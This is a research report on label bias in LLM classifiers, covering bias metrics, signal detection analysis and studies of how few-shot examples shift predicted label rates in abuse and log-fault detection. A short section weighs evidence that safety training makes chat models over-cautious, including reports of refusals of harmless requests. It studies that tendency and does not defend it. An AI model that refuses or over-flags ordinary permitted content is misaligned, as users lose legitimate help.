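# Label bias in zero-shot and few-shot LLM classifiers, and what it does to F1 scores

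## What is label bias, and how is it measured?

Label bias is a language model's systematic tendency, when classifying texts, to give one label more often than the texts warrant. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained to continue text, but with a suitable prompt it can also classify texts, for tasks such as finding abusive comments, phishing messages and faults in computer logs. A biased classifier may label half of all comments abusive when only a fifth are, or it may label hardly any abusive. The label it overuses can depend on the prompt, and can change when someone adds a few worked examples.

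In research on algorithmic fairness, "label bias" has an unrelated meaning: errors in a dataset's annotations. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for training labels that are skewed against a vulnerable group. For example, heavier policing of poorer neighbourhoods distorts the crime records from which a model learns. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses it for systematic gaps between observed and intended annotations that affect demographic subgroups unevenly. This report uses the term for a lean in the model's output, with human annotations as the reference.

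### From prompt to label

A zero-shot classification prompt contains an instruction, the label words from which the model must choose, and the text to classify. A few-shot prompt also contains demonstrations, which are labelled examples. *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection* (Zhang, Hangya and Fraser, 2025) uses a typical zero-shot prompt, in which the text is followed by the question "Is this NORMAL, OFFENSIVE, or HATESPEECH?" and an instruction to answer in one word.

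In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) wrote a few-shot prompt with several film-review sentences, each followed by "Answer:" and its label, and ended it with the new sentence and a blank "Answer:". Demonstrations like these give the model more text to continue but don't change its weights. They are often the same for every item. In *TriCalRAG*, a benchmark for finding faults in computer logs, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) put the same two worked examples before every query, so any bias they introduced applied to the whole dataset.

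A researcher can get a label from an LLM in two ways. The first is to read the label from the text the model generates. Zhang and colleagues did this, taking the first generated token (a word or piece of a word) as the label. The second uses the probabilities that an LLM computes for every possible token before it generates one. The researcher compares the probabilities of the label words at the answer position and picks the most likely label.

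*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used both methods to test 30 models on the same decisions. For 13 open models, it read the probability of each option at the answer token. It had seven closed models write a number for each option, then rescaled the numbers to sum to one. The other ten models return probabilities directly, without writing any text.

The choice of method usually makes little difference. Guo and Yuan compared the two methods in 1,502 conditions, and the share of positive labels differed by less than 0.10 in 88% of them. The main exception was a chat-tuned model with the label words "true" and "false". It wrote "true" for 69% to 99% of the queries, although its probabilities still distinguished the two classes.

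### One hundred comments

Suppose human annotators label 20 comments abusive and 80 harmless, and a model then labels the same 100 comments. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how many comments received each combination of human and model labels.

| | Truly abusive | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled abusive | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Labelled harmless | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

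"Abusive" is the positive class, the one the classifier is looking for. The usual metrics follow from the counts:

- Prevalence, the true share of positive items: 20/100, or 20%.
- Predicted-positive rate, the share of all items that the model labels positive: 30/100, or 30%.
- Precision, the share of the comments labelled abusive that really are: 14/30, or 0.47.
- Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, the share of abusive comments that the model catches: 14/20, or 0.70.
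- False-positive rate, the share of harmless comments that the model labels abusive: 16/80, or 0.20.
- Positive-class F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 0.56.
- Macro F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all classes. The harmless class has a precision of 64/70 and a recall of 64/80, hence an F1 of 0.85, and the mean of 0.56 and 0.85 is 0.71.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives a handier form of the F1 score for a class: twice the number of correct predictions, divided by the sum of the predicted count and the true count. For the abusive class that is 28/(30 + 20), again 0.56. This form shows where label bias enters, because the predicted count is in the denominator. Opitz also warns of a second metric called "macro F1", the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. It is 0.72 here, but the two versions can differ by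 as much as 0.5. Below, "macro F1" means the mean of the per-class F1 scores.

According to *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), the confusion matrix can be rebuilt from the sample size, the prevalence and the rates of correct answers in the two classes. The predicted-positive rate, for example, is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.30. More than half of the comments predicted positive are harmless because, although the model misclassifies only one in five harmless comments, they outnumber the other comments four to one.

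### Counting labels

The simplest measure of label bias compares two totals. Zhang and colleagues define the bias for a class as

relative bias = (predicted count − true count) / true count.

For the abusive class in the example, this is (30 − 20)/20 = +0.5, or 50% too many. For the harmless class, it is (70 − 80)/80 = −0.125. A positive value means over-labelling and a negative value means under-labelling. The same ten comments produce both figures, but ten is a larger fraction of 20 than of 80.

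The gap between classes becomes large on very imbalanced data. When Zhang and colleagues ran Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model from Meta, on the Civil Comments dataset, the bias was +508% for the abusive class and −44% for the non-abusive one. The lowest possible score is −1, for a label the model never uses. The highest possible score rises as the label gets rarer, and a model that labels all 100 example comments abusive scores +4 for that class. Zhang and colleagues average the absolute values over the classes to get a single overall figure, which is 0.31 for the classifier in the 100-comment example.

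Relative bias is calculated from labels alone, so it works for any model, open or closed. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that a value of zero does not mean the labels are right. A model could label the correct number of comments abusive, say 20, but pick 20 harmless ones.

A relative bias above zero need not come from a tendency in the model to favour one label. Suppose a classifier mislabels exactly 20% of each class in a set of 20 abusive and 80 harmless comments. It labels 16 comments from each class abusive, or 32 in all, which gives a relative bias of +0.6. When the positive class is rare, ordinary mistakes are enough to produce over-labelling. Distinguishing a tendency to favour one label from plain inaccuracy requires looking at the scores behind the labels.

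### The label log-odds

The label log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the model gives to the two label words:

ℓ(x) = log [ P("abusive" | x) / P("harmless" | x) ]

Here x is the text together with its prompt. If "abusive" has a probability of 0.6 and "harmless" 0.3, the log-odds are log 2, about 0.69. The remaining 0.1, spread over other words, is ignored. The label is "abusive" if the log-odds are above zero and "harmless" if they are below. Guo and Yuan call this quantity "separation" and compute it from a single pass through the model.

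For a given prompt, the log-odds can be written as a sum:

ℓ(x) = s(x) + b

The first term varies from text to text, while the second, the offset, is the same for every text. Any constant could move from one term to the other, so the split is fixed only once someone chooses a zero point.

*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) takes the true log-odds as the reference and derives the split from Bayes' rule. The true log-odds that a comment is abusive have two components: how much more likely its wording is among abusive comments than among harmless ones, and how common abusive comments are overall. The model's log-odds have the same two components, but with the model's own implicit values for each. Subtracting the true log-odds from the model's therefore leaves an error with two parts, only one of which depends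 on the text.

In the example, the true second component is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If, under some prompt, the model assigns probabilities as if half of all comments were abusive, its second component is log(0.5/0.5), or 0, and the log-odds for every comment are 1.39 too high.

### Ranking and cut-off

A classifier can fail because its scores don't separate the classes, or because its decision threshold is in the wrong place even though the scores do separate them. An offset in the scores causes only the second kind of failure.

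Suppose the log-odds are above 1 for 8 abusive and 4 harmless comments, between 0 and 1 for 6 abusive and 12 harmless, between −1 and 0 for 4 abusive and 21 harmless, and below −1 for 2 abusive and 43 harmless. Labeling every comment with log-odds above zero as abusive gives the confusion matrix above. We then add the same constant to every score.

| Constant added | Labelled abusive | Of these, truly abusive | Recall | False-positive rate | Relative bias | Positive-class F1 | Macro F1 |
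|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 30 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.50 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| +1 | 55 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.46 | +1.75 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The number of comments labelled abusive goes from 12 to 55, yet no comment has overtaken another, since adding one number to all scores leaves their order alone. A common measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly drawn abusive comment scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. It is about 0.81 in all three rows, if comments in the same band count as ties. (Macro F1, incidentally, barely separates the first row from the second, though one under-labels by 40% and the other over-labels by 50%.)

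Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, measures the two sides of this distinction separately, as discriminability (d′) and the criterion (c), which locates the cut-off. They are calculated as d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate) and c = −½ [z(true-positive rate) + z(false-positive rate)], where z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve. In the table, d′ stays at about 1.4 while c falls from 0.95 to 0.16 to −0.59.

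A positive c means the cut-off is set against the positive label. In the middle row, the cut-off is set slightly against "abusive" even though the model applies that label 50% too often. This can happen because c depends on the error rates within each class, while relative bias depends on the totals, which are mostly made up of harmless comments. A claim that a model "is biased towards abusive" should therefore state which measure it uses.

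Discriminability can also be computed from the AUC, which makes it independent of the cut-off. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for models judging whether a text came from a human or an AI. To check that the theory fits such judgments, the study changed the order of the answer options and the stated share of AI texts (20%, 50% or 80%). If the theory fits, either change should move the criterion but not discriminability.

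Good evidence from a related task indicates that prompts act mostly on the criterion, or cut-off. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight families of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. After accounting for other factors, the prompt family explained about 29% of the variation in the criterion and 8% of the variation in discriminability, which depended mainly on the model. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering. The result strongly suggests, but does not establish, that prompts have the same effect in abuse detection, because refusing a request differs from labelling a comment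 and three of the models saw only 28 to 30 requests.

Guo and Yuan studied a task closer to actual labelling and found both kinds of failure. They tested five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 20 pairs of label words, on query sets with equal numbers from each class. With eight demonstrations in the prompt, 45 of the 86 conditions they scored had collapsed, meaning the model gave one label to at least 80% of the queries and accuracy was near chance. Subtracting the batch's average log-odds from every score rebalanced the predicted labels in all 45 conditions and restored accuracy in 36.

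The return to balance is weak evidence, because subtracting an average puts roughly half of most sets of scores on each side of zero. The recovery of accuracy is much stronger evidence. In the 36 conditions where accuracy recovered, the scores had contained the answer, but a large offset had hidden it. In the other nine, which had looked the same from the labels alone, the centred scores held no information about the text, so moving the cut-off could not help.

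Scores can also be reversed, with higher log-odds for the wrong class. Gundem and colleagues illustrate this with a two-class case in which the model is right 30% of the time. Shifting the scores can raise accuracy to 50% at most, the level of guessing, and doing better requires reversing them.

### Earlier measures

Two finer measures come from *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024), which studied ten models on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. BiasScore averages the model's label probabilities within each true class, averages those results over the classes, and takes half the summed distance between that final average and an even split. The relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy (RSD) is the spread of the class accuracies around the overall accuracy, divided by the overall accuracy.

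BiasScore and RSD can differ sharply. If a model gives "yes" 0.55 and "no" 0.45 on every text, its BiasScore is only 0.05. But it always predicts "yes", so its accuracy is perfect on one class and zero on the other, and on a balanced set its RSD is 1. In Reif and Schwartz's experiments, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, lowered the RSD but often raised the BiasScore. Their models (Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon, with 7 to 40 billion parameters) are now several generations old, and the scores are of historical interest. The formulas still work for any model whose label probabilities can be read, but BiasScore is zero for an even split, whereas relative bias is zero when the predicted count matches the true one.

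## Does adding examples reverse which class a model over-labels?

Adding examples reverses which class some models over-label on some datasets. A model that labels most texts abusive without examples can label few abusive when given a few labelled examples, and the reverse can also happen. In other cases, examples reduce the existing bias or hardly change it.

We can detect a reversal only if we know the predicted-positive rate for both the zero-shot and few-shot prompts on the same texts. Most papers on abuse detection publish accuracy and F1 but not this rate. We can work it out from accuracy and a per-class F1, and we calculated many of the rates below this way.

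### Tigrinya comments

The clearest reversals in abuse detection are in Tigrinya, a language spoken mainly in Eritrea and Ethiopia. In *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced TiALD, a set of 13,717 annotated YouTube comments. They tested two large commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and two small open ones, Gemma-3 4B and LLaMA-3.2 3B, on 900 of the comments, half of them abusive. The few-shot prompt added four examples drawn at random from the training data, two from each class in alternating order.

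Without examples, LLaMA called 96.9% of the comments abusive. With examples, more than 61% of its answers were invalid, so the two prompts can't be compared directly. Gaim and colleagues give no such rate for the other three models, but it follows from their accuracy and F1 scores. The number of errors is

E = 900 × (1 − accuracy).

Each error is either a missed abusive comment or a harmless one wrongly flagged. If TP is the number of abusive comments the model catches, the F1 for the abusive class is therefore 2TP/(2TP + E), which rearranges to

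TP = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1)).

Since F1 also equals 2TP/(predicted positives + 450),

predicted positives = 2TP/F1 − 450.

With four examples, Gemma had an accuracy of 54.78% and an abusive-class F1 of 0.3228. These scores imply that it made 407 errors and labelled 151 comments abusive (17% of the total), 97 of them correctly. Applying the same steps to the non-abusive F1 gives a second estimate, and the table shows a range where the two differ.

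| Share labelled abusive (true share 50%) | Comment only, no examples | Comment only, four examples | With video context, no examples | With video context, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 62% | 17% | 22–24% | 12–13% |
| GPT-4o | 32–42% | 53–61% | 50–58% | 56–58% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15–18% | 43–50% | 27–35% | 37–39% |

For LLaMA without examples, the formula gives 98%, about a point above the published rate. The two estimates for Gemma agree almost exactly when its input is only the comment. Those for GPT-4o and Sonnet agree only roughly, so the published accuracy and F1 scores can't all come from a single confusion matrix. This may be because Gaim and colleagues ran the predictions twice and averaged the scores. Still, the ranges for GPT-4o with and without examples lie on opposite sides of 50%.

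Two of the models reversed, in opposite directions. Gemma went from over-labelling abuse to missing most of it. Its true-positive rate fell from 74% to 22% and its false-positive rate from 50% to 12%. In signal detection terms, its criterion (the cut-off for labelling a text as abuse) rose from −0.33 to 0.98, while its discriminability fell from 0.63 to 0.39. Most of the change was in the criterion, but the examples also made Gemma somewhat worse at telling the classes apart.

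The examples moved GPT-4o from under-labelling to over-labelling, replacing many missed comments with false alarms. This shift isn't visible from accuracy alone, which hardly changed (71.5% and 72.2%). Discriminability was also about 1.2 under both prompts.

Sonnet's bias did not reverse. It missed most abuse without examples, and with them the share of texts it labeled abusive came close to the true share. Accuracy rose from 64% to 79%, the largest gain in the experiment. A better cut-off could account for much of that gain, even if the examples also taught Sonnet something about abuse in Tigrinya. The estimates of its discriminability run from 1.2 to 1.8 without examples and from 1.6 to 1.7 with them, and because these ranges overlap, they don't show whether it improved.

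For the last two columns, Gaim and colleagues added the video's title and a machine-written description of it to both prompts. This context contained no labels, but it lowered Gemma's rate of abusive labels from 62% to less than 25%, most of the drop that the four examples had produced. GPT-4o's rate rose to between 50% and 58%. With the context in place, adding examples reversed neither model's lean. LLaMA's rate fell from 98% to about 70% with context alone. The balance in these models can therefore shift without labelled examples, and a model's "zero-shot lean" depends on what else is in the prompt.

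### Computer logs

The best-controlled comparison of prompting styles comes from outside abuse detection. In TriCalRAG, a log-fault benchmark by Patel and colleagues, a model judges whether five consecutive log lines show an anomaly. The benchmark uses 150 such incidents, half of them anomalous, from each of four datasets: BGL (a supercomputer), Thunderbird (a computing cluster), HDFS (a distributed file system) and OpenStack (cloud infrastructure). Patel and colleagues ran two open models, Mistral-Small-22B and Qwen2.5-14B, on three different random samples of incidents. They also reported the predicted-positive rates, so we don't need to reconstruct them.

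Without examples, Mistral-Small labelled 99% of incidents anomalous on BGL, 99% on HDFS and 100% on OpenStack. Its accuracy on those datasets was between 50.0% and 50.7%, about the same as random guessing. Qwen showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

With two fixed examples, both models under-labelled on HDFS and OpenStack, with a lowest rate of 1.6%. Mistral-Small went from extreme over-labelling to extreme under-labelling. Gemma showed a similar reversal on Tigrinya comments, although that task involved abuse and this one doesn't. Patel and colleagues don't say which classes the two examples came from, so it's unclear whether using two from the same class caused the change.

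A third prompt replaced the fixed examples with the three labelled incidents most similar to the one being classified. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step supplies material for the prompt. Patel and colleagues call a rate below 15% or above 85% degenerate. By that loose standard, only two of the eight combinations of model and dataset were acceptable without examples, compared with seven when the prompt included retrieved examples.

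On BGL and Thunderbird, the retrieved examples also brought F1 to between 0.88 and 0.94, so the models flagged the right incidents as well as a more sensible number of them. On HDFS, no prompt raised F1 above 0.69. HDFS labels apply to blocks of data whose log lines may be scattered, so a five-line window can miss the relevant ones. Some of the success on the other datasets may come from near-copies, because the search for examples excluded the incident being classified but not others almost identical to it.

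Patel and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 once each, without examples and with retrieved ones.

| Share labelled anomalous (true share 50%) | Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | Llama-3.1-70B, retrieved examples | Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples | Claude Haiku 4.5, retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGL | 91% | 60% | 92% | 57% |
| Thunderbird | 82% | 68% | 86% | 59% |
| HDFS | 39% | 53% | 11% | 24% |
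| OpenStack | 16% | 41% | 18% | 17% |

On each dataset, Llama and Claude are biased toward the same class, although they come from different companies and ran on different systems. Patel and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the dataset. Their main experiment is evidence against a simple version of this idea, since Mistral-Small labelled nearly everything anomalous on HDFS and OpenStack, where Llama and Claude under-labelled anomalies. Neither Llama nor Claude was run with the two fixed examples, so nobody knows whether their bias would have reversed too.

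Averaging over datasets would have hidden all of this. Across the four, Claude's rate without examples was 52%, almost exactly the true share.

Retrieved examples raised Claude's F1 on OpenStack from 0.22 to 0.34. Without examples, Claude flagged 27 incidents, of which 11 were anomalous; with them, it flagged 26, of which 17 were anomalous. The examples improved its choices but barely changed how many incidents it flagged, which is the reverse of what happened to GPT-4o on Tigrinya comments.

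Retrieved examples can also change how often a model predicts each class without making it better at telling the classes apart. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. They ran both models on three harmful-content datasets, with and without the five most similar posts and their labels in the prompt. With the examples, Jev generally got better at separating harmful from harmless content, while Laya's positive rate often changed without any improvement in separation.

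### Fifteen African languages

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison in abuse detection. Native speakers labelled tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. The paper tests ten LLMs with 0, 5, 10 and 20 examples in the prompt and averages the results over five prompt wordings.

Examples helped a great deal, and most of the gain came from the first five. Averaged over the languages, Gemma-2-27B's macro F1 rose from 37% with no examples to 57% with five and 59% with twenty. GPT-4o's rose from 63% to 69% with five and 72% with twenty, although five examples made it slightly worse in Hausa and Somali.

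For two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the accuracy without examples shows which class the model favoured, which these averages don't. A constant classifier, which gives every text the same label, has an accuracy equal to that label's share of the data. Without examples, Mistral-7B's accuracy is very close to one label's share, and Llama-3.1-8B's is very close to another's.

| Language | Tweets labelled "hate" by annotators | Mistral-7B accuracy, no examples | Tweets labelled "neutral" by annotators | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy, no examples |
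|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 11.1% | 11.1% | 39.5% | 39.8% |
| Kinyarwanda | 26.9% | 27.6% | 48.9% | 48.6% |
| Oromo | 45.6% | 45.4% | 41.2% | 43.0% |
| Tigrinya | 58.0% | 55.0% | 20.9% | 23.2% |

The macro F1 scores support the same conclusion. On Nigerian Pidgin, answering "hate" every time would score 6.7%, and Mistral scored 6.8%. Answering "neutral" every time would score 18.9%, and Llama scored 20.1%. Given the same tweets and instructions, Mistral seems to have labeled nearly everything hateful and Llama nearly everything neutral. This is an inference from summary scores, since Muhammad and colleagues don't publish the predicted counts, but it's hard to see what else would bring the scores so close to those of a single repeated answer in language after language.

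Five examples moved both models away from these extremes. On Nigerian Pidgin, Mistral's accuracy rose to 59% and Llama's to 61%, far above what a model could achieve by giving every text the same label.

On Twi, a language of Ghana, adding examples corrected the label bias less fully. At most 71% of the test tweets are abusive, because the test set has 698 tweets and at least 100 in each of the other classes. Labelling everything abusive would give an accuracy of about 71% and a macro F1 of about 28%. With five examples, Mistral had an accuracy of 70% and a macro F1 of 32%, and Llama had 68% and 35%. Both models had apparently switched from giving nearly every tweet one label to giving nearly every tweet the label "abusive", the most common class. Much of the rise in accuracy, from about 15% to about 70%, may therefore come from that switch rather than from learning to tell the classes apart.

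The same approach doesn't work for GPT-4o. Its published zero-shot accuracy and macro F1 are too far apart to reconcile with confidence (49% and 75% on Yorùbá, for instance), and its per-class scores are available only for prompts with twenty examples.

### Smaller comparisons

Two studies of GPT-3.5 found opposite results. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Zubair, Asif and colleagues, 2026) used the model to classify 72,771 comments in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in the Latin alphabet. About 18% were toxic. Adding five toxic and five non-toxic examples raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.91 and recall from 0.81 to 0.90. The recall figures are probably averages over the two classes, because precision calculated on that assumption is within about 0.01 of the published values. If so, GPT-3.5 labelled about 44% of the comments toxic without examples and 23% with them.

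Zubair and colleagues processed the comments in batches of 100 and took the ten examples for each batch from the batch itself, so the prompt contained the answers to ten of the comments being tested. This flaw can't explain most of the 19-point gain in accuracy, because getting all ten right would add only about two points, judging by the error rates without examples.

*Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) found the opposite with 100 messages from the video game Dota 2, 32 of them toxic. Without examples, GPT-3.5 flagged 43 messages and caught 27 of the toxic ones. With five examples, it flagged 61 and caught 30. It therefore caught three more toxic messages but raised 15 more false alarms, and accuracy fell from 79% to 67%. The sample is small, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

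*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that accept images on 500 memes, half of them hateful. Two of the models under-labelled hate both with and without examples, so adding examples did not reverse their bias. The published scores of the other two, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, are internally inconsistent under one of the prompts.

| Model and material | True share | Labelled positive, no examples | Labelled positive, with examples | Number of examples |
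|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Roman Urdu comments | 18% | 44% | 23% | 10 |
| GPT-3.5, game chat | 32% | 43% | 61% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini, memes | 50% | 37% | 42% | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B, memes | 50% | 24% | 23% | 3 |

The zero-shot prompt for the memes included a sample answer to show the required format, so it wasn't quite zero-shot. The sample answer was labeled "non-hateful", which may have encouraged the models to under-label hateful memes from the start. If so, the comparison is between a single lopsided example and three fuller ones.

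Examples can also reduce a label bias that was already small. *Case as Judge* (2026) sorted content into five categories, with and without a fixed set of examples, and reported precision and recall for each. Recall divided by precision equals the predicted count divided by the true count, so subtracting one gives the relative bias. With examples, this bias went from +10% to −1% for "hate" and from −22% to −10% for "shocking", the most under-labelled category. Precision and recall rose in every category. The examples mainly improved accuracy, and they didn't cause the model to heavily over-label any class.

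### Is there a rule?

Adding examples sometimes reverses which class a model over-labels, but the direction of the change varies. Gemma over-labelled abuse in Tigrinya comments without examples and under-labelled it with them, and Mistral-Small followed the same pattern on two of the log datasets. GPT-4o did the opposite on the same Tigrinya comments, and in game chat, examples made GPT-3.5's over-labelling worse. Models also don't always over-label without examples. In *AHA-Memes* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic memes, vision-language models given no examples missed many hateful memes because they used the "hateful" label too rarely.

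The class a model over-labels can change with the prompt, as it did for both Gemma and GPT-4o on a single dataset. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes the biases measured by Zhang and colleagues as consistent in direction across datasets and prompts. That may be true of the older models Zhang and colleagues tested, but it isn't true in general.

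Changing the dataset can also reverse which class a model over-labels, at least within a model family. *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested several models on Roman Urdu comments without examples. If 18% of the test comments were toxic, as in the data used by Zubair and colleagues, the reported scores imply that Llama-3-8B labelled about 93% toxic. The closely related Llama-3.1-8B labelled almost all the African tweets neutral. Mistral-7B seems to have labelled nearly every African tweet hateful, but it labelled only about 20% of the Roman Urdu comments toxic. That is close to the assumed share, but the model caught only about 30% of the toxic comments, so the match was mostly luck.

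Adding examples can change the share of items a model assigns to a class by 20 percentage points or more. Shifts of this size appear in large and small models, in several languages and on two different tasks, often with little change in how well the model separates the classes. Models that give nearly the same answer to every item without examples usually shift most, partly because they have more room to move. Balanced examples often bring the predicted share closer to the true one, as they did for Sonnet on Tigrinya and GPT-3.5 on Roman Urdu, but Gemma ended up much further from it with balanced examples than without any.

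Published results may also overstate how much examples help. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, left out their few-shot results because none of their few-shot prompts did as well as the zero-shot one. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a toxicity benchmark, reported that examples improved toxicity detection in only one of four models, GPT-4o, and only when the prompt included at least three. Neither paper gives the per-class scores needed to tell whether examples shifted the balance between classes.

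The larger gap is that we found no comparison of zero-shot and few-shot abuse detection that gives per-class results for a frontier model of 2026. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, a fairly recent model, but only without examples. The reversals in abuse detection therefore come from models that are now well behind the best, and we don't know whether they still occur in current ones.

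## Why do models lean towards one class when the prompt has no examples?

When a prompt contains no examples, a model's lean must come from its training, the wording of the task, or a difference between its definition of abuse and the annotators'. The best-known explanation is that safety training makes chat models over-cautious, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. Wording has clearer effects, and differing definitions explain part of the lean but probably not all of it.

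### Four older models

Zhang and colleagues tested four models without examples on seven English datasets, counting one collection twice because it has two labelling schemes. Flan-T5 XL and OPT-IML 1.3B were instruction-tuned. Llama 2-Chat 7B and GPT-3.5 were also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that human raters prefer. For the four datasets with two classes, the table gives the relative bias for the abusive class. We calculated the last row.

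| Dataset (true share abusive) | Flan-T5 XL | OPT-IML 1.3B | Llama 2-Chat 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (8%) | −32% | +112% | +508% | +86% |
| HASOC-2019 (25%) | −24% | −60% | +2% | +7% |
| OLID (28%) | −38% | −47% | +29% | +5% |
| HatEval (43%) | 0% | −52% | +15% | −16% |
| Mean | −24% | −12% | +139% | +21% |
| Mean without Civil Comments | −21% | −53% | +16% | −1% |

On average, the two RLHF models over-labelled abuse and the other two under-labelled it. Zhang and colleagues count two exceptions, OPT-IML on Civil Comments and GPT-3.5 on HatEval. But the averages depend heavily on Civil Comments. Without it, Llama's over-labelling shrinks to 16% and GPT-3.5's disappears.

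Abuse is also rarest in Civil Comments, and we can use the published F1 scores and biases to work out how much of the bias there comes from ordinary mistakes. Llama caught about 86% of the toxic comments and flagged 45% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 caught 56% and flagged 11%, and OPT-IML caught 37% and flagged 15%. The signal detection criterion was −0.48 for Llama, 0.52 for GPT-3.5 and 0.68 for OPT-IML. Only Llama's cut-off favoured "toxic", so GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML overused that label only because toxic comments were so rare.

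That explains most of OPT-IML's exception and removes much of the evidence that GPT-3.5 was over-sensitive. The rarity of harmful comments in Civil Comments also inflated Llama's bias figure of 508%. On OLID, Llama caught 73% of the offensive posts and flagged 22% of the others. With those error rates on Civil Comments, its bias would have been about +225%. The rest of the 508% arose because Llama treated harmless comments differently in the two datasets.

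The datasets with more than two classes fit the pattern less well. On HateXplain, Llama and GPT-3.5 used the label "normal" far too rarely (−74% and −69%), but Flan-T5 also underused it (−25%). On the Davidson dataset, Llama and Flan-T5 used "normal" 4% too often, and all four models overused the hate speech label, by 61% to 245%. Hate speech makes up only about 6% of that dataset, which is again part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues found no clear tendency when the classes were hate speech, offensive language and profanity, with no harmless class.

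### Is safety training the cause?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that RLHF, especially its safety component, teaches a model to label anything suspicious as abusive. They suggest that instruction tuning has the opposite effect because it includes abuse datasets in which most texts are harmless. They point out that Llama 2's developers saw more refusals of harmless requests when they added more safety data. This is the best support for the idea about RLHF because the developers changed the amount of safety training, but the result concerns refusals, not labels.

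Comparing the four models can't isolate the cause, because they differ in family, training data and size. Zhang and colleagues also chose each model's prompt separately, taking the one with the best macro F1 on development data. Llama had to answer with a digit (0 for "normal", for example), while GPT-3.5 had to answer with a word.

Dönmez, Vu and Falenska (2024), in *Please note that I'm just an AI*, found a different pattern when they asked sixteen models whether posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites were offensive. Five models over-used "non-offensive" and three over-used "offensive". The table shows some of the results on 4,347 posts, averaged over three prompts.

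| Model | Offensive posts labelled offensive | Non-offensive posts labelled non-offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 19% | 88% |
| Falcon-instruct 7B | 84% | 23% |
| Vicuna-7B | 21% | 88% |
| Vicuna-33B | 92% | 15% |
| OPT-IML 1.3B | 21% | 83% |
| OPT-IML 30B | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 89% | 83% |

Llama 2-Chat 7B labelled about half of Civil Comments toxic in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but here it missed four in five offensive posts. Its safety training was the same in both studies, so the prompt or the posts must have changed the direction of its bias. Falcon-instruct, which had instruction tuning but no RLHF, leaned towards "offensive", contrary to the prediction. The two Vicuna models leaned in opposite directions, and the larger OPT-IML was far more balanced than the smaller one. Size alone may therefore account for some of the differences that Zhang and colleagues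 attribute to training.

More recent models also break the pattern. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, compared three 7-billion-parameter models on tweets. Zephyr, which had heavy preference training, missed 73% of the offensive tweets and flagged 3% of the others. Mistral and Qwen2.5 erred the other way on hate speech, flagging 60% and 53% of the non-hateful tweets and missing about 5% and 7% of the hateful ones. Kotte notes that the models differ in too many ways to attribute these results to their training.

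Two other results from this study are evidence against general over-caution about harmful content as the cause. When asked to detect offensive language instead of hate speech, Mistral and Qwen missed more than a quarter of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged fewer than a fifth of the others. Over-caution should have appeared in both tasks. When Kotte added wording to the prompt about safety, fairness and avoiding harm, the share of tweets labelled hateful fell in all three models, from 43% to 40% for Zephyr, 75% to 70% for Mistral and 71% to 69% for Qwen. The drops are small, but over-caution should have raised the share.

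Some under-labelling is unrelated to how sensitive the subject is. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, LLM annotators missed an average of 80% of the hateful posts, giving them a fallback label such as "No". They also missed 75% of the sarcastic posts and 57% of the posts about subjects such as economics, technology and sport. The 80% figure is imprecise because there were only 46 hateful posts. But a tendency to choose the fallback label explains all three results, which safety training and imbalanced abuse data do not.

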